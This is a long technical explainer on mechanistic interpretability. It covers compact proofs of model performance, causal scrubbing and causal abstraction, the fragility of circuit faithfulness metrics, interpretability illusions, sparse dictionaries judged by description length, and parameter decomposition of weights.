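# Compressing mechanistic explanations of neural networks into parts that can be verified

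## What it means to compress an explanation of a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers start from a network's weights, the numbers set during training, and try to recover the algorithm they carry out. An optimisation procedure, rather than a programmer, produced this algorithm by adjusting the weights in many small steps until the outputs were correct. A mechanistic explanation describes how particular weights compute a network's output.

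A record of every arithmetic operation a trained network performs on every input is always available as an exact explanation, but it is as long as the computation itself and would teach a reader very little. Researchers therefore look for shorter explanations that split into components which someone can describe and check one at a time. Jason Gross, who worked on software verification before neural networks, has done much to make "shorter" measurable. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed turning an explanation into a formal guarantee about a network's accuracy and using the length of the proof as the measure. They tried this on a very small network, and most of the rigorous results in the area concern networks of about that size, far smaller than any commercial language model.

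### What a network is made of

A neural network transforms a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by grids of numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The values that pass between layers, called activations, change with the input. A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or, in toy experiments, plain numbers. An embedding matrix converts each token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for each possible output.

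Attention layers move information between token positions, and they have two parts that researchers analyse separately. The query-key part computes a score for each pair of tokens, which determines which tokens the layer reads. The output-value part determines what the layer copies from them. To output the largest of four numbers, a network needs to do little more than give large tokens high scores and accurately copy the token that scores highest.

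MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. They multiply by a weight matrix, apply a function called ReLU to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without it, a single matrix, their product, could replace the two matrices. Because of ReLU, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a layer of *n* neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns that an explanation may have to cover.

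Low-rank approximation replaces a matrix with one that has fewer independent directions. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, but a rank-one approximation of it can be stored as one column and one row, or 2,000 numbers. Ablation replaces some of a network's internal values with zero, an average, or values from another input to test whether that part of the network matters.

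### Shortening the weights or shortening the trace

It is not obvious what a compressed explanation should be shorter than. One candidate is a description of the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes roughly this approach. Its method splits a network's weights into components that together reproduce the original network, keeping each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible for any one input. The aim is to find the shortest description of the network's mechanisms.

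The other candidate is the computational trace, the full record of operations when the network runs on every input of interest. It is much longer than the first. A network that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 100 has 100 million possible inputs, and a fifth token would multiply that by 100. In Daniel Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that running his small network on every set of four numbers takes about a minute, while doing the same with a version for twenty numbers would take roughly as long as training GPT-4.

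Gross holds that the trace is the right object to compress. Filan was not convinced at first, because in Gross's own examples a small stand-in, such as a rank-one matrix, replaces a larger piece of the network, which looks like ordinary compression of the model. Gross answered with the example of a sparse dictionary, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and needs a million multiplications for each input. Replacing it with a dictionary of 16,000 entries, each with 1,000 numbers for reading and 1,000 for writing, raises the parameter count to 32 million, so the description of the layer gets longer. But if only 50 entries are active on a given input, that input needs only 100,000 multiplications.

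That saving leaves out the work of finding which 50 entries are active, which could take more computation than running the original layer. Gross counts only the time it takes to check an explanation, not the time it takes to find one, so the list of active entries can be supplied as part of the explanation.

His other argument concerns a network that computes the maximum of its inputs perfectly. "It computes the maximum" is a very short and completely accurate description of this network, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at the answer. Anyone who doubts the description still has to run the network on every input, because it leaves out how these particular weights produce that output, which a shorter trace has to show.

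This objection applies to short descriptions of a network's behaviour. It applies less to a compressed account of the weights, which can't shrink to one line without leaving the weights out. The two aims also overlap in practice. Apollo Research requires that any one input should need few components, which limits the work per input and so shortens the trace as well. Goodfire, which has developed a successor to the method, keeps the same requirement. Gross's *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* goes furthest in the other direction and defines "mechanistic" as whatever allows a more compact explanation.

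### Bushnaq's objection

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher and co-author of the Apollo Research paper, called the discussion of how to trade an explanation's completeness against its length premature. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, he wrote that he does not understand how GPT-4 can talk, in the way that a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar lacks the idea of a combustion engine, and would not be helped by a list of every plate and cable or by a better balance between the blueprint's length and its fidelity. Bushnaq's goal is a sketch of Python code that would be able to talk and that he could write himself, without relying on a numerical optimiser.

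One of the compact-proofs researchers replied that this was the wrong "length", because the brute-force version of an explanation is the program trace over every data point in the pretraining data, not the parts list or every weight in the network. The researcher then supposed that the scholar already knows that a spark forms between two pieces of metal brought close enough together, and that petrol ignites and expands. A complete frame-by-frame account of the moving car would eventually convince him that such motion is possible, and he would then have to fit the account into his head all at once. For neural networks, floating-point operations are the equivalent of the spark and the petrol, and people already understand them.

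The reply corrects the comparison but leaves much of the complaint unanswered. Bushnaq's point was that he has no working idea of the mechanism, so he has nothing yet that he could usefully shorten; he was not defending the parts list. For Gross, finding the idea of the engine and shortening the frame-by-frame account are the same job, because the idea makes most of the frames redundant. That seems right for a car. Whether it holds for a language model depends on whether the model contains anything like an engine, which other participants in the thread doubted. One thought that a short, illuminating program for GPT-4 might not exist, and another suspected that every transformer is mostly a huge collection of heuristics. A more practical suggestion was to start with the TinyStories models, some of which have only one or two layers and still write childish English, and see what a complete account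 of one looks like.

### Why parts help, and on what condition

An explanation is modular if it divides into parts whose behaviour can be verified separately. Suppose a network has two independent parts, and each can face 100 cases. Checking the parts separately takes 100 + 100 = 200 checks, while checking every combination takes 100 × 100 = 10,000. Adding a third part of the same size raises these totals to 300 and one million.

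Gross's target for a good explanation has the same form. Running a network on a whole dataset takes roughly as many steps as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of data points. He would like an explanation that someone can check in about as many steps as the number of parameters plus the number of data points, which is enough to look at everything once. For a million of each, that is two million steps instead of a trillion.

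The saving holds only if errors stay bounded when they pass from one part to the next. No explanation fits a real network exactly, so the output of one part will differ a little from the value in the explanation, and the next part will receive an input that nobody checked. The researcher therefore needs a guarantee that covers every input close to the expected one. If the account of one part is off by at most *e*₁, the account of the next is off by at most *e*₂, and the later part magnifies a change in its input by at most a factor of *L*, the combined error can reach *L* × *e*₁ + *e*₂. If ten parts run in sequence and *L* is 3 for each, an error in the first part can grow by a factor of 3⁹, nearly 20,000, before it reaches the output.

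This happens even in tiny networks. *Compact Proofs*, a set of slides on the same work (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), bounds how far apart two entries in the same row of a product of four matrices can be. Multiplying all four matrices gives the exact answer, about 1.8. Multiplying only some of them and bounding the rest gives 5.7. Bounding recursively, without multiplying any of them together, gives 97. All three are valid upper limits, but the last, which takes the least computation, is more than fifty times too large, and a guarantee built on it would probably be worthless.

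The independence of the parts must also be checked, which takes computation. For sparse dictionaries, Gross plans to pass each dictionary entry through the network separately and then bound how much pairs of entries interfere with each other. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries, so 10,000 entries make 100 million ordered pairs, each requiring about as much computation as one run of the network. Filan suggested to Gross that this could cancel out much of the computation saved. Gross hopes that a better understanding of the interactions would reduce the number.

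A network can also look less modular than it is because the researcher has divided it into the wrong units. Bushnaq imagines a language model that stores a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space of attributes such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use size, for houses and economies as well as animals. If the explanation uses animals as its units, a circuit that depends on size has a thousand small connections, and if it uses attributes, the elephant circuit has fifty. Neither choice gives clean parts throughout, and Bushnaq concludes that researchers should first look for separate circuits in the weights and then use those to identify the features.

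### What makes one explanation better than another

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) drew on the philosophy of science for criteria beyond length and accuracy. They first set conditions that any mechanistic explanation must meet before its quality is judged. It must concern the network itself and not the system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and yield predictions that a test could refute. "It computes the maximum" fails these conditions, however short it is, because it contains no causal chain.

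Among the explanations that pass, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer those with more "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They define most of these virtues mathematically. In the table, *E* is the explanation and *x* is the data available when someone devised it.

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability of the observed data given the explanation, P(*x* \| *E*) |
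| Precision | How tightly the explanation constrains the data: the expected value of log P(*x* \| *E*) if *E* is true |
| Prior | The probability of the explanation given background theory |
| Co-explanation | How much better *E* accounts for the data points jointly than one by one: log of P(*x* \| *E*) divided by the product of the P(*xᵢ* \| *E*) |
| Unification | The expected value of the same quantity, before anyone looks at the data |
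| Consistency | Freedom from logical contradiction |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description, or a short generating program |
| Fruitfulness | The probability of new data given the explanation |
| Hard-to-varyness | No small edit to *E* improves log-accuracy minus complexity |
| Nomologicity | Appeal to general laws about neural networks |

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose an explanation gives each of two events a probability of one half but also implies that they always occur together. The probability of both is then one half, instead of the one quarter we would get by treating the events as independent, and this factor of two counts in the explanation's favor.

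The table gives three definitions of simplicity because researchers have not settled on one, and the choice changes how explanations rank. A sparse dictionary looks simple if one counts the entries active on each input, but much less simple if one counts the bits needed to write everything down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat the time needed to check a proof as a kind of simplicity, and they regard the right definition as an open question.

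They also grade four existing methods. Clustering of inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders (the usual tool for building sparse dictionaries) and circuit analysis all do poorly on unification and on general laws. Compact proofs do well because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly and generally need a causal account to reach an informative bound. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs with Gross, so this assessment is not fully independent. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger networks.

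Researchers use four kinds of evidence to judge whether an explanation is accurate and short. They intervene on the network and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They run an optimiser that decomposes activations or weights into components, and examine the resulting components. They write formal proofs that bound the network's performance, and use the length of the proof as a measure of understanding. Where proof is impractical, they make heuristic estimates, which are deduced from the weights under default assumptions such as independence and carry no guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that develops such estimates, supported the work on compact proofs but expects provable guarantees for large networks to be unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* came with a draft heuristic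 explanation of the same small transformer that Gross and colleagues had used for their proofs.

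## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

The most direct way to check an explanation is to intervene on the network. If a group of attention heads plays no part in a task, replacing their outputs should leave performance unchanged. Until 2022, researchers mostly designed a new test for each explanation, which made results hard to compare. That year, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced a procedure for deriving the test mechanically from a precisely stated hypothesis.

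### Causal scrubbing step by step

The researcher first writes down two graphs. One is the network's computation, with a node for each calculation and an arrow wherever one calculation feeds another. The other is the interpretation, a smaller graph whose nodes are things a person can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?". The researcher then matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. Every arrow in the interpretation must also exist between the matching nodes of the network, and any unmatched part of the network counts as irrelevant to the behaviour.

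A small example from the Redwood post shows how the test follows from this. A network receives three digits and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first digit, part B checks the second, part D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds, and part C is irrelevant. One run of the test could go like this:

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "yes".
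2. D's value may come from any input that gives D the same answer under the hypothesis. Draw (8, 0, 4), where the first digit passes and the second fails.
3. A now needs only an input whose first digit passes, such as (4, 9, 1), and B an input whose second digit fails, such as (2, 1, 9). C gets its value from any input at all.
4. The digits that A and B supposedly ignore also come from random inputs.
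5. Compute D from this mixture and compare the output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the output is still "yes", even though the network has now processed pieces of several unrelated inputs. The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average performance with the untouched network's.

Suppose that the hypothesis wrongly leaves out B, and that all digits from 0 to 9 are equally likely. The first digit is greater than 3 in 60% of cases, and the output is then correct whatever B does. In the other 40%, the answer depends on the second digit, but B's value comes from an unrelated input and matches the correct value only 52% of the time. The scrubbed network is therefore right in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 81%, of cases. Shuffling the network's answers among the inputs would give 73%, so the faulty hypothesis recovers only 29% of the distance between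 73% and 100%. Redwood reports its results on a similar scale, using loss (a measure of prediction error) instead of accuracy.

Resampling replaces a part's activations with values from other inputs. Redwood Research preferred it to the older practice of substituting zeros or averages because researchers who call a part irrelevant usually mean that it carries no task-relevant information about the particular input. Resampling removes any such information while keeping the values typical. Researchers rarely mean that the network would work with the part deleted, since later layers may depend on its output having a typical size, for instance.

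### What happened to existing explanations

Redwood tried the procedure on two small transformers. One, which the team had already reverse-engineered by hand, had three layers with two attention heads each and classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In the team's account, two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The explanation scored 88% with added detail about how the two counting heads get their information, 84% with added detail about the third head instead, and 72% with both.

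Even these scores make the explanation look better than it is. The fully detailed hypothesis scored 72%, but that clearly doesn't mean the team understood 72% of the network. A score of zero corresponds to a loss of 4.30, which results from shuffling the labels, and the hypothesis had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always answered "26% likely to be balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57 and a score of 87%. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the scrubbed network is very confident and each mistake adds a lot to its loss, so its answers may contain more information than the loss indicates.

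The other test was of a published explanation of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. After "Dursley" has appeared once, for example, they help to predict "ley" after the next "Durs". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time and copies it. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account in a language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Resampling the output of the model's two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on text where induction is likely to help, and the team measured how much of that 0.053 increase each hypothesis recovered.

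| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Finding the match (query) | Marking the candidates (key) | Copying (value) | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Compares the last three tokens instead of one | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
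| Treats three of those heads as if they read only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The top row shows why explanations need testing as a whole. The account of copying is nearly right on its own and the account of the keys is fair, but the combined score falls to 35%, close to the product of the three separate scores. Later hypotheses scored higher, but by then the simple textbook mechanism had become a description of several interacting routes through the network. The 91% came from leaving several heads alone, which means making fewer claims about them, and the team preferred the 86% hypothesis because it was more specific.

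The people who ran these experiments drew different lessons from them. One member of the team wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score like 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but nobody could say whether an explanation with a much lower score was mostly right or nearly useless. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the original post, still considered the metric the most reasonable one available. He thought no one had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. The negative results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability, and he now recommends judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that an explanation of a small network for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a similar test, so low scores aren't inevitable.

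### What a high score can miss

A low score shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong, but Redwood Research made clear that a high score doesn't show that the hypothesis is right. If two features of the input always occur together in the data, the procedure can't tell which of them a component detects. With the parentheses, for example, a hypothesis that the two counting heads checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses scored 88%. The heads also checked the first symbol, but this couldn't be inferred from the score. Adding that check to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%.

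Omitting components from a hypothesis can also raise its score. Suppose a network uses a rule of thumb and has another circuit that suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing circuit only hurts performance, so a hypothesis that omits it will overestimate the rule's contribution. That overestimate can hide the omission of another component that helps performance.

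If two activations always carry the same unwanted noise, each with variance σ², the noise in their sum has variance 4σ². Drawing the activations from two different inputs makes the noise independent and cuts the variance to 2σ². The scrubbed network can then perform better than it should because the researcher overlooked a connection. To expose such omissions, Redwood proposed letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the score most.

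The procedure also takes a lot of computation in larger networks. It visits a component once for every path from it to the output, and the number of paths can double with each layer. Ten layers with two routes through each give 1,024 paths.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the output unchanged, while a related line of work also makes replacements that should change it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces this approach to 2020 work on transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, followed by a theory that Geiger and co-authors developed over the next two years. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalised that theory and offered it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

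Here the explanation is a program with named variables, each matched to a component of the network. An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*. The researcher runs the network on *b* but gives one component the value it has on *s*, then does the same to the matching variable in the program. Write N(*b*; Z ← *s*) for the network's output when component Z takes its value from *s*, and P(*b*; V ← *s*) for the program's output when variable V does. In the simplest case, the program abstracts the network if

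N(*b*; Z ← *s*) = P(*b*; V ← *s*) for every *b* and every *s*.

The equality must also hold when several components take their values from different sources at once. It must hold when nothing is replaced, too, which means that the program and the network must agree on every input.

In the three-digit example, take the base (1, 2, 7), where the answer is "no", and give A its value from (8, 0, 4). In the program, the check on the first digit now succeeds and the answer becomes "yes". If the network also switches to "yes", A controls the output as the program describes. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the first-digit check gives different results for the two inputs. A reader of the Redwood Research post who compared the methods pointed out that scrubbing also has an advantage: it can give the same component different values along different paths, which tests claims about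 the route information takes.

Checking the equality in full would defeat the purpose of a short explanation. The three-digit network has only 1,000 inputs, but each can be combined with 1,000 source inputs for A and 1,000 for B, which gives a billion combinations. Researchers can test a sample, but then they have no guarantee about the combinations they skip. They also have to decide in advance which components to match to which variables, and Stanford AI Lab notes that a bad guess can make them miss a causal structure that is there.

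### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

Most published work on language models uses a simpler test. Researchers pick out a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly performs a task, then ablate everything else and measure how much of the performance remains. The best-known example, described by Kevin Wang and colleagues in 2023, is a circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for ___", where the answer is "Mary".

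To isolate the circuit, the researchers replaced the outputs of the other attention heads with averages over similar sentences containing three different names. They then measured how much higher the circuit alone scored "Mary" than "John". Their faithfulness score is this margin as a percentage of the full network's margin, and it was 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full network does. Using values resampled from single sentences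 instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every word position instead of the positions the hypothesis specified. The scores also depended on how many sentences were used to compute the average.

The score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full network has margins of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by dividing first, and some scores on single sentences reached tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 87% even if the circuit's margin is far too large or far too small on many sentences.

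To check whether the GPT-2 results varied only because the circuit was a poor explanation, Miller and colleagues tested tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One of these networks computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting the connection to zero destroys the information and the network fails. An earlier comparison had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, so three automatic search methods that used resampling scored worse. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

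The question "which parts perform this task?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies what the ablation leaves in place. For the GPT-2 sentences, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include both the components that determine that a name should come next and those that select the name. If activations are instead replaced with averages over similar sentences, the circuit needs only the components that select the name. A score is still useful evidence for a claim stated this precisely. Comparing two circuits by scores from different methods is much harder to justify, and the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed all used different methods.

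### Simplified models can fail on new inputs

All these tests draw their inputs from some dataset, and a good match on that dataset may not hold on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with bracket sequences in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Each transformer had one attention head per layer and used 32 numbers to represent each position. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket, and they scored only brackets that closed at least 10 positions after they opened.

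They then simplified the second attention layer using common interpretability methods. One method kept only the few directions that capture most of the variation in the vectors that determine which tokens the layer reads. With four directions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from it. Someone who had studied only the four directions would have underestimated how well the original network generalises.

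A simplified network can also err by doing better than the original. The second layer puts nearly all its attention on a single earlier bracket, so Friedman and colleagues made it attend to exactly one. This worked well on every test set except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where the original network was about 75% accurate and the simplified one did slightly better. This simplification wasn't fitted to any data, so fitting to data can't be the whole cause of the problem.

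Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that were trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger where a prediction required one precise feature, as bracket matching does, and smaller where the model could use many local clues. If that pattern holds more widely, simplified explanations would be least dependable for the algorithm-like behaviour that researchers in mechanistic interpretability most want to describe. The models were still small and the tasks controlled, so the result doesn't show how large the gap would be in a commercial system.

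### Several explanations can pass

More than one explanation may pass a test even when the ablation and the dataset are fixed. Suppose two neurons compute the same check, and the network outputs "yes" if either is on. Setting either neuron alone to zero doesn't change the output, so the test accepts both the explanation that the output depends only on the first neuron and the explanation that it depends only on the second. Resampling would show that both are wrong here, because a random "yes" from the neuron an explanation leaves out would sometimes change a correct "no" to "yes". But resampling can miss other errors, such as those involving features that always occur together.

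Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed possible explanations for simple logical functions and small MLPs. According to *ScrubID*, a proposal for auditing circuits, they showed that more than one explanation can fit the evidence at several stages of the analysis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research teams that studied networks performing group operations (a mathematical generalisation of addition) and reached inconsistent explanations that both appeared valid.

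A stricter test could at least rule out explanations that contain needless parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) introduced statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the network's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is free of superfluous parts. Of six circuits from the literature, one that completes Python documentation passed the test for superfluous parts. Removing 20% of the connections from two others made little difference to how well they approximated the network. Trimming such circuits would make them smaller, but two circuits can disagree even when both are as small as possible.

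### The whole network as an explanation

The whole network, offered as its own explanation, also passes every one of these tests but teaches nobody anything. It leaves out nothing that could be ablated, and it responds to every interchange exactly as the network does. Redwood's scale defines 100% as the untouched network's score. Gross told Filan that he had extreme cases like this in mind when he developed compact proofs, because he wanted a measure that nobody could satisfy by cheating. Filan objected that causal scrubbing had in practice given researchers poor results for their explanations, which does not suggest cheating. That defence is fair when people write the hypotheses and want to understand the network, but it is weaker when an optimiser searches for explanations using only the score.

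One fix is to penalize size, for example by counting the nodes in the explanation, but Gross sees two problems with this. Counting the network's own nodes ties the explanation to how the architecture divides the work, when a different division might be clearer. If researchers can redraw the nodes, they can put the whole network inside a single node and report a length of one. A mild form of this occurs even when researchers aren't trying to game the count. Redwood Research's simplest hypothesis about the parentheses network reduced the model to five computations, and the node for one third-layer head contained everything in the first two layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object to counting entities in general for the same reason, since a very complicated object and a very simple one each count as one.

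The next repair is to measure the complexity inside each node. Filan suggested compressing each node's description, as one would compress a computer file, and counting the bits. A single node containing the whole network would then take many bits. But Gross answered that "it computes the maximum" would still take very few. The measure omits the work of establishing that the description fits these particular weights.

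Gross therefore wants to count both the computation needed to work out what the explanation implies and the computation needed to confirm that the network matches it. The whole network, used as its own explanation, does badly on this measure because working out its implications means running it on every input. He thinks a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing, using random replacements to confirm the match and counting the computation they require as part of the explanation's length.

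He hasn't worked this version out, and its use of sampling could cause two problems. With 10,000 random runs, a researcher can estimate a network's average accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence, however many possible inputs there are. Anyone could check "it computes the maximum" this way without looking at any weights, so an explanation of the mechanism would save much less computation. Sampling can also easily miss rare failures. If a network goes wrong on one input in a million, 10,000 random runs have only about a 1% chance of including such an input. Gross and colleagues avoided both problems in their proofs by covering every input and using pessimal ablation, which sets everything outside the explanation to the values that hurt performance most.

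## Splitting activations and weights into components

The tests in the previous section start from parts that a researcher has already proposed. In all but very small networks, finding those parts takes substantial work, and individual neurons and attention heads are often poor candidates. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one computation may be spread across several attention heads. Researchers therefore use an optimiser to search for better parts, either among the directions in which activations vary or among the weights. They have to express what makes an explanation good as a formula that the optimiser can minimise, and the methods differ mainly in that formula.

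### Dictionaries of activations

Networks appear to represent far more properties of their input than they have neurons. They can do so by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little, which causes few errors as long as only a few properties are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network for recovering the directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of numbers *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a fixed vector, a dictionary entry, and adds the results to get an approximation of *x*:

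x̂ = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise

‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second pushes most of the numbers to zero, and λ sets how much error the researcher will accept in exchange for fewer active entries. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest numbers. The researcher then labels each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.

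A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point. A transcoder has the same design but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace an MLP layer. A crosscoder is a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of many layers from all of them at once, so a property that persists through ten layers can take up one entry instead of ten. Apollo Research objects that even a crosscoder decomposes activations, which are the results of the network's mechanisms, and doesn't immediately give a way to decompose the mechanisms themselves.

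All these dictionaries share a weakness called feature splitting. A larger dictionary tends to replace one broad entry with several narrow ones, and the sparsity term rewards this even when the narrow entries explain nothing new. Researchers have found dozens of entries for the letter "P" in different contexts. At the extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every activation in the dataset would be perfectly sparse but useless.

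### Counting the bits in a dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing dictionaries by description length instead of sparsity. Suppose that someone wants to send a network's activations to a friend. They send the decoder once and then, for each token, the list of active entries and their values. If *L*₀ entries are active out of *D*, and each value takes *B* bits, the list takes at most about

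*L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits,

because naming one entry out of *D* takes log₂ *D* bits. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, the best is the one with the shortest total message.

The worked example is a published dictionary for one layer of the small GPT-2 model. The dictionary has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Each active entry takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its value, so the message takes 65 × 21.6, or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The comparison somewhat overstates the dictionary's advantage, since its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

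At the other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one entry is active at a time, but naming it takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7. Their formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits. That is still more than 1,405, so their conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin. The formula leaves out this dictionary's decoder, which would take even more bits. GPT-2's decoder holds 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits each, the saving of nearly 4,000 bits per token offsets the decoder's size after about 39,000 tokens. A decoder with an entry for every possible sequence would be too large for the saving ever to offset.

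The same accounting gives a rule for when to split a feature. Suppose two independent properties, A and B, are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary with one entry for each has 0.2 active entries on average. A dictionary with separate entries for "A only", "B only" and "both" has 0.19, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty. The average number of bits needed to send whether an entry is active is the entropy of its on-off pattern. Summed over entries, this is 0.94 bits for the two-entry dictionary and 0.95 for the three-entry one, so the two-entry dictionary gives a slightly shorter description. If A and B are still each present 10% of the time but occur together 9% of the time, the three-entry dictionary needs only 0.60 bits, while the two-entry one still needs 0.94, so splitting shortens the description.

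Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries that differed in width but had the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries broke the digits into small dots and fragments, and very wide ones stored what looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

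Besides a short message, they require that a reader be able to understand each entry alone, so that the explanation of several active entries is the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, the reader would also have to study how the entries interact. A decoder that only adds vectors meets this condition for the reconstruction, but not necessarily for what the next layer computes from the sum. The bit count doesn't cover that computation.

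### Splitting the weights instead

Apollo Research's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), decomposes a network's weights, which do the computing. It treats all the weights as one long vector and splits this into a sum of vectors of the same length. Each of these components is a candidate mechanism. For instance, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue using neurons scattered over several layers, a single component could hold all the weights involved. Removing that component should leave the output unchanged on inputs that have nothing to do with the sky.

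The training objective has three terms:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of all the components. Unlike faithfulness in the circuit tests, it concerns the weights themselves, because networks with different weights can behave alike.
- Minimality limits how many components an input needs. For each input, the method estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to the output, adds up only the *k* components with the highest estimates, and runs the network with this sum as its weights. The term is the difference between that output and the original one.
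- Simplicity penalises active components that span many independent directions or many layers. Ideally it would count the rank of each matrix in a component, but an optimiser can't follow a count that changes in jumps. The method instead adds up the singular values, which measure a matrix's strength along its independent directions, after raising each to a power below one. With a power of one half, strengths of 2 and 0 cost 1.4, while strengths of 1 and 1 cost 2, so the penalty favours concentrating the weights in fewer directions.

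The researchers tested APD on toy networks whose parts they believed they knew. The first network compresses five input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and if only the third feature is present, only the third column matters. The true parts should therefore be five matrices, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorisation can't find them, because a matrix with two rows yields at most two parts. APD recovered all five. The recovered columns pointed in nearly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, but were about 11% too short. A larger version, which compresses 40 features into 10 numbers, gave similar results.

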